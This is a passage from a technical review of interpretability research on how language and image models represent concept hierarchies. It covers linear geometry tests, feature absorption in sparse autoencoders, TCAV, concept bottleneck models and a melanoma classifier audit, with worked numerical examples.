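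They also added the vector for the contrast between plants and animals to **λ**. This raised the log odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.1 on average, but changed the log odds of a reptile over a mammal by only −0.06. The second change varied widely between word pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for a typical pair rose or fell by a factor of about three. The researchers tested the same words they had used to estimate the vectors. The changes also depend only on the word vectors and not on the text, so this is more a check on the geometry than a test of how the model processes a sentence.

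### Toasters, penguins and cactuses

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted online, reports that the same geometry appears almost everywhere. It applied the original code to five groups of about a hundred unrelated things; one group included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots looked much like those for animals. Emotion words and the word vectors of an untrained model also produced similar plots.

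According to the critique, the problem comes from the whitening. If a model has at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make every word perpendicular to every other. For example, "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus" could be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the vector for this meaningless group could be their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The difference between "penguin" and the group is (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), and its dot product with the group is (−1 + 2 − 1)/9 = 0. The two are therefore perpendicular, so "penguin" passes the test for being nested under the group. Gemma has far more words than dimensions, so this doesn't hold exactly, but the cosine between two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically differs from 0 by only about 1/√2,048, or 0.02.

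Random vectors would not pass the test, however. If the parent and child vectors are equally long and perpendicular, the cosine between the parent and the difference is −1/√2, or about −0.71. When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category, the cosines were far from 0. The made-up group passes because "penguin" is one of the words in the average. The researchers confirmed this by shuffling the vectors among the words while keeping the lists nested, so that a "mammal" list of random words was still part of an "animal" list, and the right angles remained. A cosine near 0 is therefore not evidence about meaning if all the child's words were used to estimate the parent.

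A baseline that reduces this overlap can settle the question. Park and colleagues estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosines stayed near 0 with the real word vectors but fell to around −0.2 with the shuffled ones, roughly as expected if the shuffled words have nothing in common. For simple averages of unrelated vectors, the cosine is −0.24 when the child has half of its parent's words and −0.16 when it has a quarter. A stricter version would use no shared words, which would move the −0.24 to −0.58 and make the contrast much clearer.

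The first version of the paper did not include these baselines. Kiho Park acknowledged the omission in a reply on LessWrong and described the new controls. He also answered the point about emotions, noting that the critics had plotted words for joy against a vector for "sadness" without estimating a vector for "joy". When he estimated both, the cosine between "sadness" and "sadness" minus "joy" was 0.68, so the pair failed the test, as expected for two concepts that are not nested.

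The critics also expected words for joy to have negative scores on "sadness", because the two are opposites, but the scores were centred on 0. Under the theory, any word outside the category should score 0, which answers the objection. But this means the method does not distinguish opposites from unrelated words, so it could not show that a model represents "penguin" as ruling out "puffin".

The revised evidence seems enough to show that the words in a WordNet category share a component, and that more specific categories inherit it. It is less clear that this component represents what kind of thing a word refers to. Words about fishing, as a subset of words about the sea, would probably pass the same test, even though a fishing net isn't a kind of sea.

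*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines nesting through attributes, which is closer to how inference works. One concept falls under another if its vector projects strongly onto the directions for the other's attributes. "Penguin" would fall under "bird" if it scored highly on having feathers and a beak. The paper reports that this method reliably recovers WordNet's relations in LLaMA-3 models. The method can also look for a concept that covers two others. For "sparrow" and "robin" it returned "avian". For "dog" and "wolf" it returned "predator", while the closest kind in WordNet is "canine". "Predator" describes how an animal feeds, so the method seems to have found a shared attribute rather than a shared kind.

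### Reading the parent from the child's activation

The right-angle test covers only the model's last step and only concepts that match single tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, examined earlier layers and longer names such as "Babe Ruth". They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B on hierarchies of locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms.

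For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", they approximated the model's own computation from the child to the parent by a linear map,

*R*(**s**) = **W****s** + **b**,

where **s** is the activation at the last token of "Osaka" in one layer and the output approximates the representation of "Japan" in a later one. The matrix **W** records how much each number in the later activation changes when each number in the earlier one changes slightly, averaged over examples. The researchers fitted a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. They then ran the map backwards from each parent to get a direction that its children should share, and predicted the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation.

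They fitted the maps on some branches and tested them on others. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. They kept only relations that the model had identified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the scores measure how a model represents relations it has already learned.

To test whether the directions affect the output, they subtracted the direction for the correct parent at every layer, added that for another parent and checked which one the model then considered more likely. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

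| Domain | Correct parent, linear map | Correct parent, ordinary linear classifier | Answer changed as intended, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The linear classifier did worse even though the researchers had included some of the test data in its training, because it cannot predict parents it has never seen. The scores are averages over levels with very different numbers of candidates. The organism data, for example, have 6 groups one level below the root and 87 at the next, so the score of 0.72 could combine good results at one level with poor ones at another.

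On examples that all four models had answered correctly, the maps found the correct parent 53% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and domain. The interventions were less consistent. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the maps found the correct parent 80% of the time, but intervening along the same directions changed the answer as intended only 12% of the time.

The averages hide inconsistencies between individual predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps correctly placed "dolphin" under "Cetacea" but then under "fish" instead of "mammal". They put the Chinese city of Leping in India but also in Eastern Asia, which does not include India. The method predicts each level separately, so it can get the broad group right even when it gets the narrower one wrong.

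Sakata and colleagues found that the hierarchical information occupies about 150 to 250 of the 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions in the models' activations. Each domain tends to use its own subspace, but the arrangement within these subspaces is very similar across domains. This suggests that the models represent different hierarchies in a common format.

The geometry may not be specific to kinds. Osaka is part of Japan, not a kind of Japan, and the two relations support different inferences. Anything true of every bird is true of penguins, but Japan can have a prime minister without Osaka having one. Similar geometry for locations and organisms therefore doesn't show that a model treats the two relations differently when it makes inferences.

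### Hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that this geometry needs no special mechanism for hierarchy. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. For two words *i* and *j* they measure this by

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / [½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)],

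where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the words occur together and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate probabilities. On average, *M* falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy.

Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, learns from these statistics. The dot products between its vectors approximate *M*, so one can calculate from *M* how the vectors will be arranged. The predictions are about the vectors' principal components, which are the directions along which they vary most, starting with the largest variation.

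A small example with invented values shows what follows. Take "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". Let *M* be 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two plants or two animals, and 0.2 for a plant and an animal:

| Pattern (flower, tree, bird, fish) | What it separates | Size |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.9 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Plants from animals | 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1 |
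| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Flowers from trees | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Birds from fish | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

The component that separates animals from plants is larger than the components for finer divisions whenever two animals occur together more often than an animal and a plant do. Nava and Wyart prove that this ordering holds in larger regular trees. The first component varies only with how general a word is, the next separates the two main branches, and later ones make increasingly fine distinctions. Components for divisions at the same level can be equal in size, and the measured components may then be mixtures of them.

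To test this, the researchers built word2vec vectors with 2,048 dimensions, to match Gemma 2B, and sampled many small trees from WordNet in which each word splits into two more specific ones, for three levels. The vectors showed the predicted order, and so did the Gemma word vectors in which Park and colleagues had found right angles. The selection probably favoured a clean result, because the researchers excluded words with more than one candidate meaning and used only regular trees.

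Co-occurrence can also explain why the real word vectors passed the decisive baseline. Suppose every pair of animal words has a dot product of 0.5. The average of many animal vectors then has a squared length of about 0.5. Its dot product with an animal left out of the average is also 0.5, so its dot product with the difference between that animal and the average is about 0. Shuffled words have no such common component, so they fail when the samples differ.

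#### Broad categories first

The same order can appear over time as a network learns. In 2019, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the equations for a simplified network that learns which properties things have. The network has two layers of weights and no non-linear steps such as ReLU. The training data break down into separate patterns, each with a strength *s*. From a small starting value *a*₀, the network's grasp of a pattern grows as

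*a*(*t*) = *s* / [1 + (*s*/*a*₀ − 1) exp(−2*st*/τ)],

where τ sets the speed of learning. The curve rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off at *s*. It reaches half its final height at *t* = (τ/2*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1), so the network learns strong patterns earlier.

A canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The animals also move, and the plants have roots. Each thing has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark and petals, respectively), so it shares two properties with its nearest relative and one with each of the others. The patterns are the same as in the co-occurrence example, with strengths of √7 for what all four share, √3 for the division between animals and plants, and 1 for each finer division. With *a*₀ = 0.001, the network has half-learned them at about 1.5τ, 2.2τ and 3.5τ.

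When the network has learned the broad division but not the fine ones, it treats the canary and the salmon alike. It gives both a score of 0.5 for flying, the average of the correct values, 1 for the canary and 0 for the salmon. A researcher who tested it at that stage would find a good link to "animal" but also a confident-looking mistake about fish. This fits the earlier finding that image networks match similarity of meaning most closely early in training.

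Saxe's network learns from a supplied list of properties. Nava and Wyart note that supervised theories like Saxe's don't cover methods such as word2vec, which learn from unlabeled text. They show that ordinary text can provide the same kind of structure.

#### Does the origin undermine the link?

Word2vec is a table of vectors and makes no inferences. If its vectors have hierarchical geometry, then finding that geometry in a language model is not enough to show that the model infers "animal" from "dog". To this extent, the co-occurrence account weakens the case that the model understands.

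A network may reason with a representation that it learned from word co-occurrence. People also learn much of what they know about kinds from hearing words used together, and they can reason with that knowledge. The intervention results suggest that at least some models use hierarchical directions when they answer. Co-occurrence seems to explain where the links in these models came from, but it does not show that they are spurious.

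The account would be more damaging if the geometry followed co-occurrence where co-occurrence and kind disagree. The theory writes the probability that two words occur together as

*P*ᵢⱼ = *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ[*C*(distance) + εᵢⱼ],

where *C* depends only on their distance in the hierarchy and εᵢⱼ is whatever is left over. Nava and Wyart mostly set ε aside, which is reasonable for explaining the average pattern. However, ε is probably large for "hummingbird" and "feeder" or "penguin" and "iceberg", and these are the pairs that could separate kinds from mere associations. A good test would check whether "penguin" still contains the "bird" component in full, given that it so often appears with ice and fish.

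*M* is also symmetric, so the direction of the link must come from something else. The first component could provide that direction, since it varies with how general a word is. A model's layers may also add structure that its word vectors lack, which would fit Hu and colleagues' finding that co-occurrence could not explain the relations that language models share.

### When a specific feature takes over from a general one

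An SAE can make a link look absent even when the network has it. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. An "animal" feature might be active for cats, horses and otters but not for dogs, because the SAE's "dog" feature also encodes that a dog is an animal.

The example from the start of the section, where "animal" is (2, 0, 0) and "dog" is (2, 1, 0), shows why training encourages this. An "animal" feature with the value 2 and a dog-specific feature with the value 1 rebuild "dog" perfectly, with a total of 3. A single feature that points along (2, 1, 0), with a value of √5 (about 2.24), also rebuilds it perfectly. The second option has fewer active features and a smaller total, so its sparsity penalty is lower.

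The SAE also has to keep the "animal" feature inactive for dogs, which it can do with its input weights. If those weights are (1, −2, 0), the feature gets 2 − 2 = 0 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", which is at (2, 0, 1). Absorption can therefore happen even if the network doesn't treat dogs as exceptions.

Park and colleagues suggest that SAEs would have trouble with hierarchies because the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap so much. They recommend using "animal" together with differences such as "mammal" minus "animal", which would separate cleanly. That solution has the larger total in the example, so the usual penalty works against it.

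Chanin and colleagues, who named the problem in 2024, studied it with the first letters of words because every word's first letter is known. They found features that seemed to detect a particular first letter but did not activate on some words that began with it. On those words, a more specific feature carried the information. To measure absorption this way, a researcher first trains a probe on the raw activations to recognise the general property. The researcher then collects cases that the probe gets right but the general feature misses, and checks whether another active feature points partly in the probe's direction. Absorption is the share of cases with such a feature.

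Matryoshka SAEs (2025) reduce the problem by training nested dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own. It has no room for a separate "dog" feature, so its "animal" feature has to cover dogs too.

With an ordinary SAE, the "animal" feature is inactive for pictures or sentences about dogs, even though the first coordinate of the network's activation for "dog" is still 2, the same as for any other animal. A researcher who tested the link by checking whether the feature is active would wrongly conclude that the link was missing. Suppressing the feature would seem to confirm this, because nothing would change. The directions of the two features also have a cosine similarity of 2/√5, or about 0.89, even though the features are never active together. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence of a missing link unless a probe for "animal"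 also fails on the raw activations for dogs.

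## Testing whether the label depends on the parts and properties of the thing

A network can represent "striped" and "zebra" close together without using stripes to recognise zebras. To test whether it uses stripes, a researcher has to change the network's representation of stripes and see whether the score for "zebra" changes.

### The TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced an influential test of this kind called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The researcher moves a picture's activation **a** a tiny distance along the concept's CAV **v** and measures how fast the score for label *k* changes:

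*S*(*x*) = lim₍ε→0₎ [*h*ₖ(**a** + ε**v**) − *h*ₖ(**a**)] / ε = ∇*h*ₖ(**a**)·**v**,

where *h*ₖ is the function that the remaining layers compute. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which *S* is positive. If moving along "striped" raises the zebra score for 84 of 100 zebra photographs and lowers it for the other 16, the TCAV score is 0.84.

A meaningless vector can score just as high. In the last layer of a typical classifier, *h*ₖ is **w**ₖ·**a** + *b*ₖ, so its gradient is **w**ₖ for every picture. Every zebra picture then has the same sensitivity, **w**ₖ·**v**, and any vector gets a TCAV score of 0 or 1. Gradients vary more in earlier layers, but they may still be similar for pictures of the same class. A single CAV trained to separate two random sets of pictures could therefore easily score 0.84.

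A real concept should give consistent scores when the researcher repeats the procedure. Kim and colleagues typically refit the CAV 500 times with different random counterexamples and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. Suppose that 20 runs for "striped" average 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while 20 random CAVs average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the difference is √(0.05²/20 + 0.20²/20), or about 0.046, so the gap of 0.33 is about seven standard errors and almost certainly not due to chance.

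However, a significant result does not mean that the effect is large. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of only 0.52 would be more than four standard errors above 0.5. The score also does not reflect the size of each sensitivity. If "grass" raised the zebra score very slightly in all 100 photographs, it would get a TCAV score of 1 and rank above "striped", even if "striped" had a thousand times more effect on most of the photographs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use the magnitudes instead.

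"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" applied TCAV to two networks trained on ImageNet and found that "striped" mattered for classifying zebras and "red" for fire engines. "Female" also mattered for aprons, which is a bias in the data and not part of the concept of an apron. "Dotted" scored highly for zebras in one layer, but the significance test rejected it.

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. They varied how often the captions were wrong, then tested each network on pictures without captions to measure how much it had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely followed this reliance. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers, the networks trained with more wrong captions relied on the picture more. This is good evidence that TCAV can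 detect what a network uses, although a caption is much easier to separate from a picture than stripes are from the rest of a zebra.

### Grading eye disease

In the original medical case, a network graded photographs of the retina from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, with 0 meaning no disease. Doctors look for different signs at different grades, such as microaneurysms or scars from laser treatment. At grade 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At grade 1, microaneurysms scored highly, as they should, but so did a sign labelled HMA, which indicates a higher grade.

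Kim and colleagues connect this with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate (grade 2). The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at grade 1. This explanation is incomplete because HMA raised the score for grade 1, which by itself should make the network grade moderate cases as mild, the opposite of its actual mistake. HMA could still explain the mistake if it raised the grade 2 score even more, but checking this would require measuring its effect on that score for the same photographs. The case shows that TCAV can find a disagreement between a network and an expert that is worth investigating.

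### Unstable and entangled concept vectors

The score also depends on which random pictures serve as counterexamples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the same network and concept may score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, text, tables and multimodal data were consistent with this result.

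Unlike the CAV, the TCAV score doesn't always settle down as *N* grows. For large *N*, the fitted CAV is approximately **v** + **e**/√*N*, where **v** is the vector it approaches and **e** is random error. If a picture's sensitivity to **v** is exactly 0, the sign of its measured sensitivity depends only on **e**, however large *N* is. Suppose that 70 of 100 zebra photographs have clearly positive sensitivities and the other 30 have sensitivities of 0 and similar gradients. The score will then keep jumping between about 0.7 and 1 from run to run. Averaging over more runs reduces this variation, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

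More runs do not help if the CAV represents the wrong thing. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a CAV entangled with a second concept if pictures that show the second concept have larger dot products with the CAV than pictures that do not. If the CAV for "flippers" also picks up "sea", a high TCAV score for "penguin" could partly reflect the sea. Nicolson and colleagues re-examined a published use of CAVs on a skin cancer classifier and found that entanglement made some of the explanations uninterpretable.

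Nicolson and colleagues found two further problems. A CAV can depend on where the concept appears, so that a CAV for "striped" represents "striped on the left". Also, a CAV in one layer generally has no equivalent in another. Suppose a concept adds 1 to a unit and the next step is ReLU. If the unit is at 3 for one picture and −5 for another, the output rises by 1 for the first and stays at 0 for the second, so no single vector in the later layer has the same effect for both. The researchers still think CAVs are useful, but recommend fitting them in several layers, checking that related concepts are related as expected, and mapping any dependence on location.

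Even a CAV that separates the examples perfectly can give the wrong sign. Suppose that a network's activation is

**a** = *t*(1, 0) + *n*(1, 1),

where *t* is 1 for striped things and 0 for others, and *n* is unrelated noise. Subtracting the second number from the first gives *t* exactly, so a classifier will choose the direction (1, −1). But stripes change only the first number. If the zebra score is *a*₁ + 2*a*₂, adding stripes raises it by 1, while moving along (1, −1) lowers it by 1. The TCAV score for "striped" will be 0 when it should be 1. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proposes predicting the activations from the concept labels instead of the reverse. For a concept that is simply present or absent, the resulting vector is the difference between the average activations with and without it, which in this example is (1, 0).

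### Unit tests on 18 invented classes

Removing a concept from the activation is a more drastic test than moving the activation slightly towards the concept. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) included removal in a set of four tests based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts, which holds that complex concepts are made up of simpler ones.

The researchers generated pictures of 18 invented classes with names such as "dax" and "blick". The classes cover every combination of three layouts (horizontal, vertical and ring), three shapes (rectangle, oval and polygon) and two outlines (clean and fuzzy). A dax, for example, consists of ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal layout. Because the classes are invented, the researchers can be certain which properties belong to each one, which is much harder for real categories.

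They tested five image networks, two trained from scratch and three pretrained (one on ImageNet and two from CLIP). They used each network's activations to train linear probes for the attributes and a linear classifier for the class names.

| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The label changes correctly when only a relevant attribute of the picture changes. | Passed, with about 98% accuracy |
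| Types | A probe for an attribute also works on classes absent from its training data. | Passed, with about 75% accuracy or better |
| Modularity | After removal of one type of attribute, its probe fails but the other probes still work. | Largely passed |
| Causality | After removal of one type of attribute, the classifier has to guess about that type but not the others. | All five networks failed |

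For the grounding test, the researchers created sets of pictures that differed only in the attributes, with the positions and sizes of the shapes kept the same. They also made the task harder by giving each class its own colour in 99% of the training pictures. When they broke the link between colour and class, the pretrained networks were still right 75% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. So these networks relied on colour as a shortcut to some extent, but much less than they could have.

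The modularity and causality tests both use projection. If **u** is a direction of length 1 that separates the layouts, the researcher replaces each activation with

**a**′ = **a** − (**a**·**u**)**u**,

which has no component along **u**. The method that Lovering and Pavlick used, iterative nullspace projection, can repeat this by fitting a new classifier to what is left and removing its direction too. They report results after the first round.

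A dax and a slup differ only in layout, so a classifier without layout information should confuse them. It should still distinguish a dax from a blick, which has a different shape. After the removal, however, all five networks' classifiers still identified the layout far more often than the 33% expected from guessing, and the same happened with shapes and outlines. Further rounds of removal did not help, because they also damaged the other attributes.

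#### Why the causal test stayed open

After the removal, the attribute probes failed, as intended, but the classifier still worked. Lovering and Pavlick suggest two explanations but could not tell which was correct. The network may represent "horizontal oval" as a concept of its own, alongside "horizontal" and "oval", and the classifier may use only the combined one. Or the removal may have left some of the attribute behind, for example because it removes only linear information.

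A small example shows why the second explanation is plausible. Suppose the network stores a layout value *t*, which is 1 or −1, in two places, so that **a** = (*t*, *t*), and the probe reads 0.8*a*₁ + 0.6*a*₂. Projecting out (0.8, 0.6) leaves (−0.12*t*, 0.16*t*). The probe now returns 0 for every picture, but a classifier that reads the second number can still recover *t*. The probes and the removal procedure learned from the same classes, so they probably found similar directions. If so, the probes would have failed after the removal regardless of how much information was left, and this half of the modularity result is weaker than it looks.

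Lovering and Pavlick also tested whether the network combines parts into wholes across its layers. Attributes became readable in earlier layers than classes did, and the accuracy for classes was close to what combining the attribute probes would predict. But until the last layer, the probes and the classifier mostly made mistakes on different pictures. This isn't conclusive either, because two systems that are guessing will disagree even if they rely on the same information.

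Lovering and Pavlick thought that better removal methods might change the result, and such methods have since appeared. LEACE, a method from 2023, makes the average activation the same for every value of an attribute while changing the activations as little as possible. This provably prevents any linear probe from detecting the attribute. When LEACE's developers removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models, the models became worse at predicting text, which is evidence that they had been using that information.

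This kind of removal would make the test on invented classes more informative. If a class's average activation were the sum of separate vectors for layout, shape and outline, equalising the layouts would make the averages for "dax" and "slup" identical, leaving a linear classifier very little to distinguish them by. If it could still distinguish them, the network would probably be representing "horizontal oval" as more than the sum of its parts. For the pretrained networks, however, the researchers had added the classifier themselves, so the test would still show only what that classifier gets from the activations, not how the network arrives at its own labels.

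### Correcting concepts in a bottleneck model

In a concept bottleneck model, the label depends on named concepts by design, so a researcher can overwrite a concept's value. Suppose the model gives a penguin only 0.2 for "flippers" and the weight from "flippers" to "penguin" is 4. Correcting the value to 1 adds 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 to the penguin score. Experts can use such interventions to fix mistakes, and researchers can use them to test whether a concept has the effect it should.

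*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) used interventions to compare ways of connecting concepts to labels. A plain bottleneck model adds up weighted concepts, which makes it hard to express that an arctic fox has either white or brown fur but not both. The researchers' version first combines pairs of concepts with logical operations such as "and", "implies" and "exclusive or". They corrected the most misleading concept or combination for each bird photograph and measured how much the probability of the right label rose. It rose by an average of 0.52 in the logical model and 0.21 in the plain one, even though they corrected two concepts at a time in the plain model.

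Pairing concepts at random worked as well as learning which ones to pair, so the logical model's gain is not evidence that it had learned which concepts are related in meaning. The gain may come mainly from its more flexible final step. In a separate test on synthetic pictures, the model recovered rules that the researchers already knew, but the test involved only a few simple shapes.

#### When a concept's value says more than its name

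Interventions can also expose leakage, in which a concept's value carries information about the label beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose a bottleneck model trained to distinguish penguins from seals learns to output 0.95 for "flippers" for penguins and 0.85 for seals. Both values correctly indicate flippers. But if the last layer computes the penguin score as 100(*c* − 0.9), where *c* is the concept's value, the score is 5 for penguins and −5 for seals. The layer can therefore distinguish the two animals using a concept they share.

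If an expert now confirms that a seal has flippers by setting *c* to 1, the score rises to 10 and the model labels the seal a penguin. The correct intervention produces a wrong label because the label depends on the value of "flippers" but not on whether the animal has flippers.

Restricting the values to 0 and 1 prevents this kind of leakage. In the comparison by Vemuri and colleagues, a model with values rounded this way labelled 63.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 75.2% for the plain model. Some of the difference may be due to leakage, but rounding also discards legitimate information about how certain the network is. Corrections helped the rounded model more, with a gain of 0.31 compared with 0.21 for the plain model. This would be expected if the rounded model's concepts carried less hidden information, but the two models may differ in other ways.

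### Concepts with sub-concepts

Concept embedding models give each concept a whole vector, which leaves more room for extra information. For example, a model trained only on the label "contains vegetables" might represent onions and carrots with different vectors. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) train sparse autoencoders on each concept's vectors, treat the resulting features as possible sub-concepts, and then train a new model that explicitly places the sub-concepts under their parent concept.

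The new model estimates the parent's probability from its sub-concepts:

*p* = ½(*p*⁺ + 1 − *p*⁻),

where *p*⁺ is the probability of the likeliest sub-concept that implies the parent, and *p*⁻ is that of the likeliest one that rules it out. If "onions" has a probability of 0.9, "carrots" 0.3 and the likeliest sub-concept of "no vegetables" 0.2, then "vegetables" gets ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. When an expert marks onions as present, the model automatically marks vegetables as present too.

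On five datasets, the average AUROC for the discovered sub-concepts was between 0.85 and 0.93. These averages are somewhat inflated because Hill and colleagues included only sub-concepts that matched a known concept with an AUROC above 0.7. For ImageNet, they asked 20 people whether each sub-concept was an example of its parent. People answered "yes" or "they are the same" 67.9% of the time, compared with 4.0% for randomly chosen words. They agreed 54.8% of the time that a picture showed the named sub-concept, compared with 0.9% for random pictures. Correcting the sub-concepts generally improved the labels, but some corrections had no effect or made the labels very slightly worse.

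The model's structure guarantees that onions imply vegetables, so finding that link in the finished model is not evidence that training produced it. The original vectors are more informative, because they were trained only on the coarse labels but already contained distinctions that people recognised. The structure can also misrepresent how sub-concepts are related. When an expert corrects the model by marking onions as present, the model sets every other sub-concept of "vegetables" to absent, including carrots, even if the picture shows both.

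### Auditing a melanoma classifier

Researchers can use TCAV or a bottleneck model to test only the concepts they have thought of. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, tried to account for every unit in a layer. For each unit, they collected the pictures that activated it most, cropped them to the relevant part and averaged the crops' vectors from a CLIP-type network. They then compared this average with written descriptions of valid and spurious concepts. A separate method estimated how much each unit contributed to each label. Units that contributed a lot but matched neither the valid nor the spurious concepts were candidates for inspection by hand.

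The researchers first audited an ImageNet classifier. For "ox", it relied on horns and fur but also on carts, palm trees and Indian people, who often appear in photographs of oxen at work. When they generated pictures that combined all three spurious cues without an ox, "ox" was among the classifier's top five labels more than half the time. For all 26 other classes they checked, the classifier relied partly on spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel".

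In the medical audit, Dreyer and colleagues compared a VGG-16 network, an older design, with the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. The letters stand for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. The researchers translated these into visible concepts such as an asymmetric lesion, a ragged border and a blue-white veil. "Evolving" is the hardest to translate because a single photograph does not show change over time, so they used a crusty surface as a sign of it.

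The network had units for several valid concepts, including the blue-white veil and irregular streaks for melanoma and a regular border for harmless moles. But it also relied strongly on reddish skin and blue plasters as evidence against melanoma. It relied on rulers slightly more for melanoma than for other conditions. Reddish skin, plasters and rulers should not affect a diagnosis. The labels for the units came from another network trained on pictures of skin lesions, so some labels may be wrong.

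Dreyer and colleagues then tried to correct the network in two ways. They removed 40 units that they had labelled as spurious from the 512 in the second-to-last layer, and separately retrained the network on pictures to which they had added artefacts at random. Both approaches improved accuracy on clean test pictures, and melanoma accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

However, removing the units did little to reduce the network's dependence on the artefacts. When the researchers added a red tint to pictures of other conditions, the pruned network's accuracy still dropped by more than 20%. Only retraining strongly reduced the effect. Pruning probably had little effect because other units also carried information about red skin, much as the layout could remain in the activations of the invented classes. An audit can therefore correctly identify units that respond to a property but miss other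 ways the property affects the label.

### Depending on a property without knowing why it matters

Even a perfect result in such an audit would show only that the network depends on the right properties. A simple program could add one point for each ABCDE criterion and report melanoma at three points. Increasing any criterion would increase the total, so all five would have TCAV scores of 1. Removing a criterion would lower the total by one point, as it should, and an expert could correct any entry. The program would pass all these tests without representing anything about tumours or why they tend to have irregular borders.

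A dermatologist who understands the reason for a criterion can tell when it doesn't apply. If a scar has distorted a harmless mole, the dermatologist might give its asymmetry less weight. The program would still add a point for asymmetry. A more demanding test would check whether a network relies less on asymmetry when something other than a tumour explains the asymmetry. But the network could have learned to do this for scars from enough pictures of them, so the test should use explanations that are rare or absent in its training data.

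A network can depend on the same feature for a good or a bad reason. It might use the ruler's markings to judge the diameter of a mole, as a doctor would, or it might have learned that doctors are more likely to measure suspicious moles. An audit could find that the ruler mattered in both cases. To distinguish them, a researcher could change only the markings, so that they imply a diameter of 3 millimetres in one version of the picture and 9 in the other. A network that used the ruler to measure the mole should give the 9-millimetre version a higher melanoma score, while one that only detected a ruler should score both about the same.

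## Testing whether a new fact spreads to related things

A network could learn from its training data that stripes matter for zebras or that irregular borders matter for melanoma. Another way to test a network is to give it a fact that was not in the data and check what else it applies the fact to. People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones tend to expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales. Psychologists call this property induction. The person uses a category not only to sort things but also to decide how far the new fact extends.

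To test whether a new fact spreads to related concepts, psychologists use properties that their participants know nothing about, and researchers who study language models often use an invented word. Familiar properties are unsuitable because a model may have stored "penguins have beaks" as a separate fact instead of inferring it from penguins being birds. A model told that birds are "daxable" almost certainly has no stored fact about whether robins are, so its answer has to come from the relation between the two concepts or from some bias in how it answers such questions.

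### Penguins, bees and cabinets

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four language models questions of the form "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" They took 44 general categories and 1,281 specific ones from THINGS, the collection of objects that Muttenthaler and colleagues also used, and formed 2,016 pairs in which the second category is a kind of the first. They added another 2,016 pairs in which it isn't.

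The added pairs match a general category with non-members, half of them similar to the category and half dissimilar. For "bird", the similar non-members include bees and the dissimilar ones include cabinets. The researchers measured similarity in two ways and built a set of 4,032 pairs with each. One measure uses word-sense vectors computed from text. The other uses vectors fitted to people's odd-one-out choices, and on this measure bees have a similarity of 0.92 to birds, while penguins have 0.82. A model that relied on similarity alone would therefore extend a new property of birds to bees more readily than to penguins.

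Taxonomic sensitivity is the share of pairs for which the model prefers "yes" for a member or "no" for a non-member, so guessing would score 0.5.

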